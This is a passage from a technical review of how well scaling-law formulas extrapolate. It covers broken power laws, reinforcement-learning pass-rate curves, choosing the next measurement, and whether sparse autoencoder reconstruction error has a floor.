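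The broken power law lost its lead on images because Lee and colleagues measured a higher error for it than the 2022 paper did. Their average error for it on ImageNet is 0.012, compared with 0.006 in 2022, while their average for M4 is 0.016, the same as in 2022. They used code from Caballero and colleagues, but it did not specify how to choose the number of breaks or whether to discard early points, and they got no answer to their follow-up questions. The 2022 paper does describe how to make both choices, by setting aside the largest of the fitted points and keeping whichever option predicts them best. Lee and colleagues tried four versions of this rule, and the average error ranged from 0.041 to 0.058 on images and from 0.038 to 0.099 on double descent.

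That variation is far larger than the gap between the broken power law and M4 on images. There is no evidence that Caballero and colleagues used held-out points to choose breaks, but outsiders cannot rule it out. How strict a held-out test is depends on the rule for making such choices, and researchers need to fix that rule before looking at the larger runs.

Lee and colleagues' own method avoids committing to one formula. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves by drawing segments from M3 and M4, joining up to four of them, making some segments rise, and adding noise. They then trained a network to predict a probability distribution for each later point from the early part of a curve. Once trained, the network needs no curve fitting, and it had the lowest average error on every group in the table. But by the published definition of the calibration score, its stated confidence typically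 differed from the observed frequency by 23 to 34 percentage points.

Those probabilities also leave out the risk of a further break in the curve. For falling curves with breaks, Lee and colleagues always placed the cutoff in the last segment, so the network never had to predict one. They did this because almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, and allowing for it would have made the predictions too vague to be useful. This is reasonable for predicting the next stretch of a curve, but a long-range forecast would be too confident if breaks are common.

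### Decision trees and other ordinary learners

Researchers asked the same question about simpler learners, such as decision trees, well before large language models existed. The 2022 survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* also distinguishes the form that fits best from the one that predicts best.

The evidence here favours power laws, but not in every case. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes one study of decision trees in which a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets, and another study in which a power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. Three studies found stronger evidence of departures from power laws. In one case, problems with yes-or-no inputs gave exponential curves, while problems with continuous inputs gave power laws. The largest study in the review found that power laws often fit well but are not always preferable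 to other forms.

*LCDB 1.1* (2025), the successor to the learning-curve database LCDB 1.0, reports that curves were harder to fit with the usual formulas if they temporarily got worse with more data or did not flatten steadily. These formulas are MMF4, y = (ab + c·x^d)/(b + x^d), which is M4 with s = 1 and different letters, and WBL4, y = c − b·e^(-a·x^d), a stretched exponential. Neither can represent a curve that changes direction, so ranking them on such curves only shows which is the less bad approximation.

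### Several scale variables at once

Real training runs vary in parameters, data and training time together. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to this case. Its formula gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 image tasks (61%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (89%). On held-out runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the formula's error was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the sum of two power laws and a floor.

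The most informative comparison is with three reduced versions of the new formula. Given enough breaks, all four versions can approximate the same set of curves, but the reduced ones omit some of the rules for combining terms. One such rule is that each variable sets its own limit, so enlarging the model while the dataset stays fixed can lower the loss only so far. The most successful reduced version won 22% of the image tasks, and another won the one language task that the full formula lost.

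This partly answers the objection that a broken power law can fit anything. Equally flexible formulas predicted less well, so flexibility alone does not explain the results. The assumptions built into each formula also matter, and a held-out test can compare them even when the formulas fit the original data equally well.

### From twice the scale to a thousand times

Most of these wins are at no more than twice the fitted scale, but forecasts often extend much further. On a logarithmic axis, a factor of 1,000 is about ten times as far as a factor of 2, so if only a formula's slope is slightly wrong, a 1% error at twice the fitted scale grows to about 10% at 1,000 times the fitted scale. An error in the curvature usually grows faster.

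Forms A and B from the opening example agree to within 1% up to x = 100. At x = 200 they differ by 0.8%, which is smaller than the average error of every method in the table above, but at x = 100,000 they differ by 17%. A test at twice the scale can therefore rule out a formula with an obvious fault, but it often cannot distinguish a slow decline from one that is approaching a floor.

A recent study of repeated training data shows a law passing a short test and then partly failing a longer one. When text is scarce, developers can train on the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Let U be the number of distinct tokens and R the number of epochs. Lovelace and colleagues proposed the law

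L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·R)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ.

The last term penalizes overfitting and keeps growing as R increases. A rival law by Qin and colleagues replaces R with an effective number of epochs that levels off, so extra passes eventually stop helping but never increase the loss. A third law, by Bryant and Liu, caps the loss at that of uniform guessing. These laws can predict similar losses over a few epochs and very different losses over many.

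Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, added a term to each law for ensembling (averaging the predictions of separately trained models). They fitted the laws to runs of up to 4 × 10^18 operations and scored them on the rest, the largest of which used about twice that. The extension of Lovelace and colleagues' law had the lowest error, both on these runs and on another group's. It also accurately predicted three new points with twice the compute of the largest runs in the sweep.

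Baron and colleagues then used the law to choose configurations for budgets up to 12 times larger than in the sweep. With ensembling, the results followed the predictions. When they restricted the same law to single models, the observed loss drifted away from the prediction as compute grew, and eventually rose. They suggest that with single models, the law had to extrapolate to far more parameters or epochs than the fit had covered. Ensembling kept both moderate, so using 12 times the compute required a much shorter extrapolation in either one.

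Baron and colleagues also found that the original law, with its published constants and 100 million distinct tokens, predicts the lowest loss at around 10^18 operations and a higher loss for somewhat larger budgets. Lovelace and colleagues had tested only budgets at which the predicted loss was still falling. In Baron and colleagues' experiments, the loss did rise when the training settings were kept fixed, but adjusting them for each run postponed the rise. Passing a held-out test is therefore evidence about one training recipe, and a better recipe can follow a different curve.

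The broken power law has also been tested on longer extrapolations. In 2022 Caballero and colleagues reported accurate predictions for runs more than ten times larger than the largest one fitted, both for image classifiers and for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model published in eight sizes. For GPT-3 they fitted seven sizes and predicted the largest. A formula with one break has six constants, so seven points leave little to check the fit against. Caballero and colleagues also explain that these tasks had little random variation between runs, and that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points.

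Their longest extrapolation reaches more than 100,000 times beyond the fitted data. It uses OpenAI's published results for how well models trained with increasing compute predicted the company's internal code, with GPT-4 as the held-out point. This shows that a smooth curve can remain predictable over that range, but it is one point on one curve, and OpenAI had already published the result. Caballero and colleagues give no scores for M1 to M4 on this case, so it doesn't show that the broken power law was needed. The 2026 formula also extrapolated accurately to ten times the scale in several variables at once, though on a small artificial task in which models learn whether the number of ones among four particular bits in a string of forty is odd or even.

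Caballero and colleagues accept that sharp breaks limit all such forecasts. In 2022 they could extrapolate a sudden improvement in four-digit addition only when they had data from beyond the break, and in their 2026 paper they likewise conclude that the fitted points must lie close to each break. This is because the slope in their formula barely changes until the scale is near a sharp break. With f = 0.2, only 3% of the change in slope has happened by half the scale of the break. By a tenth of that scale, only 0.001% has happened, which ordinary noise would hide completely.

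## Longer measurement ranges: reinforcement learning curves that turned out to level off

When two formulas agree over the fitting range, the most direct way to choose between them is to measure beyond it. This is often practical in reinforcement learning, where researchers can fit a curve to the first part of a training run and then let the run continue. In this kind of training, a language model attempts problems, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more frequent. Researchers usually track the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot exceed 1, so every pass-rate curve has a ceiling, but that ceiling could be 0.65 or 0.95.

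### A predicted ceiling of 1.0 and a real one near 0.65

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor). Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They described the pass rate R at compute C with a sigmoid:

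R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The rival formula was a power law that approaches its ceiling from below, R = A − D/C^B.

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
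| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The run levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it only to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, which left little of the curve to forecast.

Yet at high compute the two formulas give nearly the same curve. The sigmoid contains the factor 1/(1 + u), where u = (C_mid/C)^B. When C is much larger than C_mid, u is small and 1/(1 + u) is close to 1 − u, so the sigmoid is approximately R = A − (A − R₀)·C_mid^B/C^B. This is the power law with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B. For this run, C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70, which gives the following shares of the total gain.

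| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Matching power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | −277% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 82% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 98% |

The power law that is right at 50,000 hours gives absurd values at 5,000, so a fit that includes the early points has to use different constants. With compute on a logarithmic axis, this power law gets flatter all the way along, while the sigmoid gets steeper until C_mid. A power law fits the early stretch best when it bends as little as possible, which means a small exponent and a high ceiling. That is why dropping the first few thousand hours lowered the predicted ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74.

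According to the sigmoid, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours, so the second half of the run tested only the last few percent. The result is strong evidence against a ceiling of 1.0 but weaker evidence for this particular levelling formula. Khatri and colleagues also searched only for sigmoid ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so their procedure could never have returned 1.0, although the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside those limits. Refitting the sigmoid to the whole run gave 0.655, which differs by less than the margin of 0.02 that they estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

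The sigmoid extrapolated well only for training recipes that stayed stable. One widely used recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and a sigmoid cannot describe a falling pass rate. The 0.65 ceiling is also not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. In one comparison, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a ceiling of 0.71. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that the training data and the quality of the automatic checker can also move the ceiling, and treats the equation as a reading aid rather than a universal law.

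### Sigmoids and straight lines in 2026

Some later papers adopted the sigmoid. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), for example, uses it to summarise how reward rises with compute. Other papers used a straight line in the logarithm of compute, R = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref), which has no ceiling.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with the line. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas often fit almost equally well. For the maths-only model's scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, R² was 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the line.

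After the extension, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line increasingly overpredicted its scores. The two fitted curves for the mixed run on AIME 2024 differ by about 1 percentage point at step 200 and by about 6 points at twice the compute. Doubling the compute was therefore enough to tell the two forms apart, but the better form differed between two very similar runs.

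A straight line fits so well because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. With B = 1.7, the stretch from a quarter to three quarters of the total gain covers a 3.6-fold range of compute, and a line can follow it to within 1% of the total gain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a line for this reason. The team trained models on chess games and then, with reinforcement learning, on chess puzzles. Only the smallest models in the reinforcement learning stage, with 20 million parameters, trained for long enough to show a ceiling, and the team estimated that the larger ones would need about ten times more compute per run. Their line is a local approximation to a sigmoid, so its good fit isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. Its slope also depends on which part of the curve the data cover. On the easiest puzzles, the larger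 models soon came close to the maximum, so their fitted slopes were low.

In other cases, the line and the sigmoid describe the same agents on different measures. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games and gave each agent an Elo rating, a measure of relative strength, by comparing the scores of every pair of agents on the same game levels. The rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line made good predictions at up to 100 times the compute used in the fit. The average game score did not extrapolate this way. In the game Starpilot, ten times more compute added 241 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points means odds of winning of 10^(d/400), so the stronger agent would win 80% of comparisons with the weaker one. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate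 is then 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^0.60), which is Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid with a start of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

More than one formula can describe a curve that clearly levels off. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) treats a single exponential, which earlier researchers had fitted to reward curves, as a limiting case of a more general model. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a stretched exponential with a ceiling beat a power law on all four long training runs. Both formulas have three constants, so the advantage did not come from extra flexibility. The ceilings were less certain, because for two of the four models the upper end of the interval rose substantially when the error calculation allowed for longer runs of related neighbouring points.

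### Rule discovery and unfair budgets

The same pattern appears well outside language models. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* could not identify the levelling constant from its short runs, as the opening section described. It also followed five runs for 500 rounds and compared three formulas by AIC at several cut-offs. The table shows the number of runs in which each formula was best.

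| Rounds used in the fit | Power law | Stretched exponential | Levelling power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 200, 300 or 500 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Up to 100 rounds, the better-fitting formula keeps changing, and from 200 rounds it is always the levelling formula. In a forecasting test on the same five runs, however, the plain power law did better every time. With both formulas fitted to the first 100 rounds, its typical error over the next 400 was between 11 and 130 rules, compared with 78 to 504 for the levelling formula. The fits to the long runs put the bend at roughly 900 to 1,700 rules, and the runs ended with 912 to 1,210, so they had only just reached it. The first 100 rounds ended before the bend, and according to the study, the levelling formula fitted to them probably put it too early.

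Two real libraries of computer-checked mathematics gave opposite results. When fitted to the first half of mathlib's 60-month record, the levelling formula predicted the second half with an error of about 3,300 files, compared with about 23,900 for the power law. For the Mathematical Components library, the power law's error was 67 times smaller than the levelling formula's. The mathlib result is somewhat fragile because the fitting software failed badly when given all 60 months.

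Osei (2026) gives a cleaner example in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*. Osei simulated an organisation that divides a budget among people according to their predicted benefit, under a rule that two groups must receive equal benefit on average. The predicted benefits satisfy the rule, but the real benefits differ between the groups, and this gap grows with the size of the prediction error, σ. Osei asked whether the gap keeps growing as σ increases.

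Osei first varied σ from 0 to 3 and fitted five formulas. The power law had an exponent of 0.97, which is practically a straight line. A levelling exponential, c·(1 − e^(−σ/τ)), fitted somewhat better, but its constant τ, which sets where the curve bends, was 8.3, far outside the data. Osei then extended the sweep to σ = 20. The straight line's error was now 30 times that of the best formula, and τ fell to 3.95. If the two exponentials agree at σ = 3, the first implies a ceiling about 75% higher than the second. The short sweep therefore gave some correct evidence that the curve levels off, but a very poor estimate of where.

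### When the fitted bend lies outside the data

Osei describes the first fit as extrapolating and the second as interpolating. Most levelling formulas have a constant that locates the bend, such as C_mid or τ, so it is quick to check which kind a fit is. If the constant's fitted value is larger than the largest scale measured, the fit is extrapolating, and both the position of the bend and the height of the ceiling are guesses.

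When σ is well below τ, the levelling exponential is approximately (c/τ)·σ·(1 − σ/(2τ)). The first part, (c/τ)·σ, is a straight line whose slope gives only the ratio c/τ, so the ceiling can be estimated only from the small correction σ/(2τ). Similarly, well below C_mid, the sigmoid's gain is approximately (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B, a rising power law. With B = 1.7, doubling the total gain and increasing C_mid by 50% would hardly change the early part of the curve.

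In one extreme case, Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve to the maths run's scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The data ended at step 200, but the fitted midpoint was at about 20,000 steps. The model scored 0.35 at step 200, while the fitted ceiling was 1.0, the highest value the procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the midpoint weakly identified.

A bend inside the data is a better sign, but it doesn't guarantee that the sigmoid will extrapolate well. The maths run's midpoint on AIME 2024 was at step 77, well within the fitting range, yet the run as a whole went on to follow the straight line more closely. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the same scores gave a fitted ceiling of 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in training steps. Data well past the bend probably helps. Khatri and colleagues' fitting range ended at 4.6 times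 C_mid, where the sigmoid had made 93% of its gain, while the AIME 2024 fit ended at 2.6 times its midpoint, with 82% of the gain made.

### Choosing the next measurement

Measuring further costs money, so it matters where the next point goes. Statisticians call this optimal design for model discrimination. The classic criterion, T-optimality, comes from two papers that Atkinson and Fedorov published in 1975. As *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) explains, it selects measurements that make the wrong formula's lack of fit as large as possible. The procedure is:

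1. Assume that one formula is true, with the constants from the current fit.
2. For each possible new measurement, refit the rival formula to the old data and the new point together, so that it gets every chance to adapt.
3. Calculate how badly the refitted rival still misses, relative to the noise.
4. Choose the measurement for which this miss is largest.

Suppose, for example, that form B from the opening section (the power law with a floor of 0.2) is true, and a researcher has eleven measurements, spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis from x = 1 to 100, each with a random error of 1%. The plain power law that best fits these points is y = 0.995·x^(−0.0998), which is almost exactly form A. The next table shows what one more measurement would add. The separation is the gap between form B and this fitted power law, measured in standard errors that include both the noise in the new point and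 the uncertainty in the extended power law. Evidence grows with the square of the separation. The last column assumes that the resources a run needs are proportional to x.

| Next x | Gap | Separation (standard errors) | Squared separation per 1,000 units of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.2% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 600 | 2.7% | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
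| 1,000,000 | 30% | 10 | 0.1 |

Ignoring cost, the best choice is the largest x available. The best value per unit of cost is at around x = 600, only six times beyond the data. But two runs at 600 give a separation of 2.3 and cost 1,200, while a single run at 1,000 gives 2.5 and costs less. Repeating a run averages out the noise in the new measurement, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in a power law extended from the old ones. Continuing an existing reinforcement learning run is cheaper still, because the researcher pays only for the additional training.

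The calculation depends on constants that nobody knows yet. With a floor of 0.05 instead of 0.2, form B would stay close to a power law for longer, and the useful measurements would be further out. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) notes that Atkinson and Fedorov recognised this problem and proposed versions that average over the plausible constants or guard against the worst case. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (2016) also lists adaptive designs, in which the researcher takes a measurement, refits the formulas and then chooses the next measurement.

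The choice of which formula to assume true also matters. If form A is true, a power law with a floor can always match it by setting the floor to zero, so no measurement can rule it out. A result of 0.251 at x = 1,000,000 would rule out a floor of 0.2 but not a floor of 0.001, and further measurements could only lower the largest floor that still fits.

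## Width and sparsity sweeps: does sparse autoencoder error have a floor?

Whether sparse autoencoder error follows a power law or a power law plus a floor affects what this research method can achieve. When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will stand for one recognisable thing, called a feature.

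Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their version works as follows:

1. The dictionary has n entries, each of which is a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors. The number n is the dictionary's width.
2. An encoder gives every entry a score for the current activation vector.
3. The SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero.
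4. A decoder multiplies each of the k remaining entries by its score and adds up the results, together with a constant vector.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the original vector.

Some of the resulting entries for GPT-4 responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

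Reconstruction error is usually measured as the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, divided by what that squared difference would be if the SAE always returned the average activation. An error of 1 is no better than returning the average, and an error of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation remains unexplained. Rebuilding an activation vector is a little like describing a photograph in k words from a vocabulary of n. A 16-word description has to leave out more than a 64-word one. A larger vocabulary helps at any length because it has more specific words.

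### The law of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, continuing each run until it had nearly stopped improving. They fitted the errors with one formula in both variables:

L(n, k) = e^(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

For any fixed k, this is a power law in n plus a floor. The exponent is 0.017 + 0.042·ln k and the floor is 0.267·k^(−0.085), which give the following values.

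| Active entries k | Exponent for width | Floor | Error at about 1 million entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.211 | 0.407 |
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.277 |

More active entries make the error fall faster with width. They also lower the floor, but an eightfold increase in k, from 16 to 128, reduces it by only 16%.

The formula must fail as k approaches d, the number of values in an activation vector, because d entries pointing in independent directions can add up to any vector exactly. The error can then be zero without a wide dictionary, yet the formula has a floor of 0.12 at k = 10,000. Gao and colleagues therefore restrict it to small k. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, their trends began to bend at around k = 256 and had clearly broken by k = 512. At that point the SAE had many entries active on a large share of tokens, and width made much less difference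 to the error. The solution resembled principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most.

### Two forecasts at k = 32

With k = 32, the law becomes L = 1.493·n^(−0.163) + 0.199. A researcher who had only its values at about 16,000 and 1 million entries, and drew a power law without a floor through those two points, would get L = 1.161·n^(−0.085).

| Width n | Law with floor | Power law without floor | Difference |
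|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0% |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.425 | +1.4% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0% |
| 16,777,216 | 0.299 | 0.281 | −6% |
| 1,073,741,824 | 0.250 | 0.197 | −21% |

The two curves differ by at most about 1.4% over a 64-fold range of widths. At 1 billion entries, the power law predicts an error just below 0.199, which is unreachable at any width under the law with a floor. The two laws differ more in the width they predict for a given error, as is usual with flat curves. An error of 0.25 requires about 66 million entries under the power law and about 1 billion under the law with a floor.

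The values at 16 million entries are forecasts under both formulas. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size on 40 billion tokens, but left it out of the fit because they did not have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving. A complete run would be a useful test, since a gap of 6% should be easy to measure. They found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as n^0.65, so an SAE 16 times wider needs about 6 times as many tokens. If compute per token is proportional to width, the whole run needs nearly 100 times as much compute. Stopping early would leave the error too high, which at the largest width would look just like a floor.

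### Why a floor was a surprise

Gao and colleagues initially expected SAE error to have no floor. A language model's loss has one because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE is given the same vector that it has to reconstruct. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, by having an entry for every possible direction. A larger k can do at least as well, so in principle the floor at infinite width is zero for every k.

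Adding a floor nevertheless improved their fits substantially. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones improve more slowly with width. To test this, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. Ten times as many entries therefore cut the error by 45% on real activations but by only 9% on noise, where halving the error would take 34 million times as many entries.

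If part of an activation behaves like noise, the total error is a sum of two power laws, one steep and one nearly flat. Over any range of widths that researchers can train, the flat one is hard to distinguish from a constant. The fitted floor of 0.199 is best read as an error that hardly falls over the measured range. The practical question is whether it stays nearly flat beyond that range, at widths that someone could train.

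### Too few widths to see a floor

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted SAE error without a floor. They trained SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts, where an embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text. For each k from 16 to 128, they fitted a plain power law in n and reported exponents from 0.12 to 0.18, with R² above 0.93.

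Their dictionaries, however, were only two to nine times as wide as the embeddings, a 4.5-fold range. Over the same range of widths, Gao and colleagues' law at k = 32 departs from a straight line on log-log axes by less than 0.2%, despite its floor of 0.199. Embeddings may well scale differently from GPT-4's activations, but a floor of that size would have been practically undetectable in this experiment. The fit therefore supports a power law within the range tested but provides almost no evidence about whether the error has a floor.

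*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measures far more SAEs, but at most layers they cannot identify the floor. The 844 published SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a collection that covers all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most layers have only two widths: 16,000 and 65,000 entries in the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger one. At a fixed k, each of these layers gives two errors, but a power law plus floor has three constants, so any floor from zero to just below the smaller error can fit both points exactly.

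Zaher and colleagues fitted a law without a floor at every layer. They fitted a law with a floor only at six layers, three in each model, where they had more data, with up to seven widths. The choice of form changed the explanation as well as the forecast. Across the three layers in the smaller model, the exponent without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as the activations became more curved, which looks like a large difference in how much width helps. With a floor, the exponents were all between 0.38 and 0.40, and the layers differed mainly in the height of the floor.

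They also compared the law with a floor against three more flexible alternatives, including a sum of two power laws. The law with a floor had the lowest AIC at five of the six layers. The sum of two power laws reduces to a power law plus a floor when one exponent is zero, so at those five layers the data did not justify an extra parameter that would let the floor decline slowly. The evidence this gives for a flat component is modest, for two reasons.

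Insufficient training is one possible source of an apparent floor. The SAEs with 1 million entries were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what they would need if the n^0.65 rule holds and the narrowest SAEs were fully trained. Their errors are therefore probably too high, which would create or exaggerate a floor. Porian and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where an unsuitable training set-up changed the exponent but the fit remained good.

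The other is data selection. Zaher and colleagues discarded 19 of 212 values before fitting, mostly at the two largest widths. Some broke the rule that error must not rise with width. Others had a local exponent that was implausible or increased with width. An increasing exponent is evidence against levelling off, so discarding those values favours a floor.

### Dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues propose that some layers are harder to reconstruct than others because of the shape of their activations, which may lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible vectors. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for instance, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it sits in three-dimensional space.

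Their estimates of dimension and curvature predicted the exponents fitted without a floor for whole blocks of held-out layers, with an R² of 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger. The best formula based only on a layer's depth had an R² of −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. At the six richer layers, the fitted floors also ranked in the same order as dimension and curvature. But with only three layers per model, random rankings would match a given order in both models 1 time in 36.

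Dimension and curvature are positively correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues varied them independently across 150 artificial manifolds, with dimensions from 4 to 16. They trained SAEs with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096. All widths followed the same stopping rule, which removes most of the concern about training. The table shows how much of the variation each property explained (R²) among the 113 curved manifolds with a dimension of at least 7.

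| Quantity | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the widest dictionary | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The 13 flat manifolds had errors below 0.00002. This is expected, because 16 entries can span a flat 16-dimensional space and the SAE could use 32. A curved manifold bends out of any such space, so the SAE has to cover it with many small patches, each with its own entries.

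A rough calculation gives dimension and curvature the same roles without an error floor. If a patch has width w, a flat approximation misses the manifold by an amount proportional to curvature × w², so the squared error is proportional to curvature² × w⁴. The number of patches n needed to cover a d-dimensional manifold is proportional to w^(−d), so the squared error is proportional to curvature² × n^(−4/d). Dimension sets the exponent, curvature scales the error, and the error tends to zero as n grows. A real SAE's simple encoder may not divide the manifold this well, but the calculation shows that high error at the widest dictionary doesn't necessarily mean that the error has stopped falling.

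Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that curvature leaves an error that even infinitely many dictionary entries cannot remove. But the error in their argument depends on the size of the neighbourhood that each set of entries covers, which shrinks as entries are added. The argument also conflicts with Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE. Zaher and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they describe the "wall" as an error that width reduces only slowly over trainable sizes and leave the infinite limit open.

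### Dark matter: evidence for a floor

The studies so far infer a floor from the bend in the total error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) instead divides the SAE's reconstruction error, which it calls "dark matter", into parts and looks at how each part changes with width.

For each SAE, they trained a linear regression to predict the error vector (the original activation minus its reconstruction) from the original activation. They fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

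As dictionaries became wider, the linear error shrank. At a fixed number of active entries, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models. Engels and colleagues assumed that this would continue and fitted the total error with a power law plus a constant. The fitted constant was larger than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain at very large widths.

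Other results suggest that the two parts differ in kind. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and learned entries that were less interpretable. If the nonlinear error consisted of ordinary features that the first SAE was too small to learn, a second SAE should have found them. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

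This is the best evidence for a floor at practical widths, because one component is visibly flat while another falls. But it is not independent of *The Geometric Wall*, because the Gemma measurements in both come from the same collection of SAEs, in which the widest had short training. "Roughly constant" could also describe a very slow decline. A component with the exponent that Gao and colleagues found for noise would fall by only 15% between 16,000 and 1 million entries.

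A floor for one kind of SAE would not necessarily be a floor for every method. Engels and colleagues found that choosing the active entries more carefully for each activation barely reduced the nonlinear error, while using the output of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more.

### Feature manifolds: power laws without a floor

A theoretical model by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, leads to the opposite form, a power law with no floor. They start with simple features that are either present or absent, each of which needs one dictionary entry. They rank features by frequency and assume that the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The best dictionary of n entries then covers the n most common features. The remaining error is the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional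 to n^(−α). This error approaches zero as n grows because every feature eventually gets an entry.

In the model, a feature can also be a manifold. Days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with 4 dictionary entries, or with 8 or 24 that each cover a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss keeps falling slightly as entries are added. They assume that the error on a feature with m entries falls as m^(−β).

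A dictionary of fixed size is best divided among features when one more entry would reduce error by the same amount for any feature. The number of entries for feature i is then proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

| Case | Total error falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| β greater than α | n^(−α) | n |
| β less than α | n^(−β) | n^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

When β is less than α, most new entries cover common manifolds more finely instead of capturing new features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, multiplying the number of entries by 10 multiplies the number of features found by only 5.4. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, and an SAE with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

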